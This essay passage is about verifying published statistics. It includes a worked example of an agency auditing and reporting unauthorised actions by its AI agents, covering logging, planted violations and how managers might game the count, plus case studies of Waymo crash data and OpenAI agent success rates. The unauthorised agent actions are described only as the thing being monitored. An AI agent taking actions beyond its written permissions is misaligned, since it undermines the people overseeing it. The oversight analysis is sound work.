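The penalty should depend on whether the figure is published, never on how high it is, because an agency that loses money for reporting 36 unauthorised actions has a reason to find fewer of them.

### When a published count changes behaviour

People may change what they do once they know that outsiders are watching a number, even without a formal penalty. The FBI's searches for Americans may be an example. Some witnesses feared that audits and discipline were deterring staff from necessary searches, and some told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that colleagues had decided the "juice is not worth the squeeze", partly because two offices reviewed every search labelled as concerning an American.

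This second-hand evidence is weak. Some staff who ran searches didn't find the audits a significant burden, and nobody at the FBI or the inspector general's office had analysed why the number fell. But senior officials took the risk seriously enough to remind staff that they must run the searches they need. Witnesses also worried about a planned training tool that rates a proposed search as low, medium or high risk. They feared an employee might abandon a proper search rated high risk instead of writing a better justification.

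Staff can also move activity into a category that attracts less attention. The FBI runs some searches to find evidence that could help a criminal defendant, which prosecutors must hand over. The American Prospect reports that these searches rose from 113 to 1,083 in 2025. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a critic of the programme, suspects staff are misusing the category. But Justice Department lawyers approve searches for litigation in advance, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, which makes widespread misuse less likely.

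Managers at the invented agency could lower their count of unauthorised actions by widening the agents' written permissions, so that the same behaviour became authorised. They could also stop giving agents difficult but valuable work, or discourage reviewers from looking closely. The agency can reveal these changes by publishing how often it widened permissions and how many tasks it withdrew.

It should also look for mistakes that a lower count would hide. At the FBI, experienced agents would read a random sample of closed cases and mark those in which someone should have searched but didn't. If that number rose as searches fell, Congress would know that part of the decline came from skipping searches that should have been made. The invented agency could also review tasks that its managers took away from AI agents and check whether the people who did them instead were slower or made more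 errors.

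## Combining the methods and judging a published figure

None of the methods protects a figure against every failure, so a publisher has to combine several. In the table below, "stops" means a failure can't happen without outsiders noticing, "helps" means the method makes the failure less likely, and "nothing" means the method has no effect. The column for leaks covers only what readers could work out from the published figure.

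| Method | Leaks | Wrong arithmetic | False records | Missing records | Flattering definition | Publishing only good news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bands | helps | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Differential privacy | helps | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Multiparty computation | nothing | helps | nothing | helps | nothing | nothing |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | nothing | stops | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |
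| Secure enclaves | nothing | helps | helps | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Cleared auditors | helps | stops | helps | helps | helps | helps |
| Fixed calendars | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing | stops |

Multiparty computation, proofs and enclaves protect only the records. They don't prevent leaks through the published figures, because a reader can still subtract one figure from another, such as 22 from 36.

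The table entry for differential privacy is "helps" rather than "stops" because noise large enough to hide a whole programme would swamp the agency's count. A developer protecting single users among a million could enter "stops" instead.

Enclaves protect against false records better than proofs do because an enclave can run the labelling program on the secret logs, so no manager can change a label. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle also cover the labelling without revealing the logs, but it would need far more computing, and neither FlashProve nor Sable is built to hide the text the model reads. Multiparty computation helps find missing records because two organisations can privately compare their lists of the same runs.

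No method prevents false records, missing records or a definition chosen to make the figure look better. Auditing is the only method that helps in every column of the table, but readers have to trust the auditors, so the agency still needs a proof that it calculated the figure correctly and a fixed publication schedule.

### One complete release

The invented agency's figure for 2027 would take almost fifteen months to produce:

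1. **Register the definition.** In December 2026 the agency publishes its definition of an unauthorised action, the publication date and the bands it will use, each twice as wide as the last. It also promises that if even a band would expose a programme, it will announce that it is withholding the figure.
2. **Commit to the logs.** From 1 January a logging system that programme managers can't reach signs and numbers every record. Each night the agency sends a fingerprint of the day's log, padded to a fixed size, to the legislature's auditor, a court and a university.
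3. **Sign the labels.** Software picks out suspicious runs and reviewers from outside the programme classify them. The auditor checks their decisions and signs the final labels with a key that the agency doesn't hold. The auditor's own copy of the software signs the rest.
4. **Sample the records.** After each quarter, public random numbers select runs labelled clean for the auditor to read. Over the year the auditor reads 3,000 of the 20,000 riskiest runs and 12,000 of the other 380,000, and finds no violations. The auditor also compares the logs with the agency's computing bills, in case a programme logged nothing.
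5. **Prove the total.** The agency counts 36 unauthorised actions and gives the auditor and the cleared legislative committee a proof that the signed labels add up to 36.
6. **Check for leaks.** The committee's count of 22 is already public, so an exact total would reveal the twelfth programme's 14 and fail the agency's test that no reader can rule out a count of three for any programme.
7. **Coarsen the figure.** The registered band of 20 to 39 passes, because the twelfth programme could then have had anything from 0 to 17. The agency also rounds its number of runs to the nearest 100,000.
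8. **Publish on the set date.** The statement comes out on 1 March 2028 with the auditor's verdict.

Some of these steps interfere with each other. A public proof that the total is 36 would reveal the number that the band hides, so the agency must make a second proof that shows only that the total lies between 20 and 39.

Planted cases cause a similar problem. The auditor adds 50 fake violations during the year to test the reviewers, and these have to stay in the log because deleting them would break the nightly fingerprints. When the year ends, the auditor opens the sealed list of fakes and signs each one as "planted", and the proof leaves those entries out of the total.

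The agency skips multiparty computation, since one office can see all 12 counts, and noise, since the band tells the public more.

The final statement might read:

> **Unauthorised actions by our AI agents in 2027**
>
> In about 400,000 operational runs, our agents attempted between 80 and 159 unauthorised actions and completed between 20 and 39. Fewer than 10 did harm. The rate of completed actions was between 4 and 12 per 100,000 runs. An unauthorised action is one that the agent's written permissions did not allow. Repeated actions against the same target in one run count once. The figures exclude tests. We registered this definition, these ranges and today's date in December 2026 and have not changed them. The legislature's auditor signed the labels, compared our logs with our computing bills and read 15,000 runs labelled clean. The auditor found no missed actions, but there could still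 be up to about 95. Our reviewers caught 45 of the 50 violations the auditor planted. We are withholding exact counts and results for individual programmes for security reasons. The auditor has seen them and gave the verdict "confirmed". Anyone can check our proof that the signed labels add up to totals within these ranges.

A sceptic who distrusts both the agency and the auditor can still confirm that the signed labels add up to totals in those ranges, that the agency kept to its registered definition and date, and that the logs match the fingerprints held by the court and the university. But the sceptic has no reason to believe the labels are right or the logs complete.

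A reader who trusts the auditor can estimate the true number of completed actions. It is probably between 22 and 43 if the reviewers catch about 90% of real violations, as they did with the planted ones. But the planted cases may have been unusually easy to spot, and the sample alone is consistent with as many as 134.

Neither reader can tell whether one programme caused most of the trouble. They also wouldn't see a rise from 20 to 39 the following year, because the band would be the same. The committee has the exact counts and would have to ask about both points.

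### A cheaper version

A smaller agency that has, say, 20,000 runs a year and can't afford cryptographers should publish its definition and release date in advance, which takes a few days at most, and bring in a cleared auditor for two weeks. If it can manage a third step, it should send the auditor a fingerprint of its log every night, which an ordinary programmer could set up quickly.

The auditor should spend the two weeks tracing the computing bills, asking staff what else is running, reading the riskiest runs and planting some violations to test the reviewers. If the reviewers caught 27 of 30 planted violations, their true detection rate would probably be between 73% and 98%. Reading random runs marked clean would be less useful. At ten minutes each, the auditor could read 480 in 80 hours, and even if none contained a violation, there could still be about 125 missed violations.

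This version leaves out the zero-knowledge proof because it protects only against arithmetic errors, which the auditor can catch with a spreadsheet. The agency must still compare its figure with related totals that are already public, but this takes only a few subtractions.

Two rival governments that can't agree on an auditor should instead spend their money first on independent recordings of each other's activity and on proofs that both can check.

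### Questions for a reader

A reader can judge someone else's figure by asking about the same steps:

1. What counts as an event, and what does the publisher divide the total by?
2. Did the publisher fix the definition and the date before seeing the result?
3. Who decided which cases counted, and what do they gain from the answer?
4. What activity could the records leave out?
5. Can an outsider recalculate the figure, or has one inspected the records?
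6. What did the publisher withhold, and does it admit to withholding it?
7. Could chance or a change in the mix of activity explain the result?

### Waymo's injury crashes

In September 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo announced that its driverless cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 271 million miles (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026) gives the reduction as 82%. Together the two figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

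Waymo explains the comparison on a public data page. The edition with data up to March 2026 covers 220.6 million miles and also shows an 82% reduction. An injury crash is one where anyone was hurt, inside or outside the car, whoever was at fault. The denominator is miles driven without a human driver on ordinary streets, excluding freeways. The human rate comes from police records in the same areas, weighted towards the places where Waymo drives most.

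Press accounts can make such a comparison sound more exact than it is. Quartz (2026) described the human drivers as travelling "identical routes during the same timeframe". Waymo's page instead describes weighted averages for areas, and Waymo acknowledges there that it can't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

To check Waymo's figure, outsiders can download the mileage for each city, the human crash rates and a list of Waymo's crashes, each with the number of the report that Waymo had to file with the federal road safety regulator. Waymo's cars had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.91 for human drivers, so they can confirm the 82% reduction themselves.

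They can also test Waymo's assumptions. The company raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.7 and the reduction about 73%. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but about 56% of the crashes expected of human drivers, because the human rate there is so high. Leaving the city out lowers the reduction to about 71%, and making both changes lowers it to about 57%, which is still large.

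Another objection is that Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty, so there are fewer people in them to hurt. Waymo answers that crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%, and these don't depend on whether the car had passengers. This is fairly convincing, but it doesn't settle how the cars compare on fatal crashes. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to publish a separate comparison for those.

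Readers have to trust Waymo to count its miles and report its crashes accurately. The regulator can investigate inconsistent reports, so hiding an injury crash would be risky. Waymo publishes the comparison voluntarily and could stop, but there is little sign that it publishes only when the results are favorable. It reported the same 82% at about 170 million miles, and it records changes to its method. In its release notes, Waymo (2025) states that it left Atlanta and Mountain View out of the comparison because its cars had driven too little there, and it reports no crashes in Atlanta and two in Mountain View.

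Outside evidence also favours Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's page lists the institute as a research partner, so the two have some connection. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, was sceptical because crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. That is a good reason to focus on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags, since driverless car companies must report even minor bumps that human drivers rarely mention to the police.

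### OpenAI's research tasks

In November 2026 OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI used an updated method for the comparison and that the task lengths are estimates of human effort.

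OpenAI's September 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, describes an earlier version of the method. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and its data covered most but not all of its staff's use of the agents.

Leaving out uncertain tasks could change the success rate substantially. If the November figure also omits them, and they make up 30% of all tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%, depending on how many of them the agents completed.

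The rise since March is also hard to interpret because, as OpenAI acknowledges, researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code to run models for users. If those were the only two kinds of task, increasing the share of monitoring from 10% to 40% would raise the overall success rate from about 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

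Different definitions also make it hard to compare companies' figures. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that "leading" meant completing most of a task under human supervision, so the 26% and the 46% measure different things.

Outsiders can't see OpenAI's tasks or the agents' work on them, so they have to trust the labels, the time estimates and even the division. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing its doubts and some unflattering results. Its September report showed that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. But in the same report, OpenAI used its own measurements to announce that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, so it had a reason to measure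 generously. It also set no date for its next update, so it could delay a disappointing one.

Commentators drew large conclusions from the data within days. The Rundown AI took it as a sign that AI development could speed up dramatically. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that influential forecasts greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks AI can complete. The figure is reasonable evidence that the agents can do a substantial share of the work researchers give them, but it is too uncertain to settle that argument.

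OpenAI could make its figure much more credible without publishing any tasks. An outside evaluator with confidential access could choose 300 tasks at random and judge them without seeing the classifier's answers. If no outcomes were uncertain, this sample would estimate the success rate to within about 6 percentage points. OpenAI could then publish the evaluator's result beside its own, along with the share of tasks that neither could judge.
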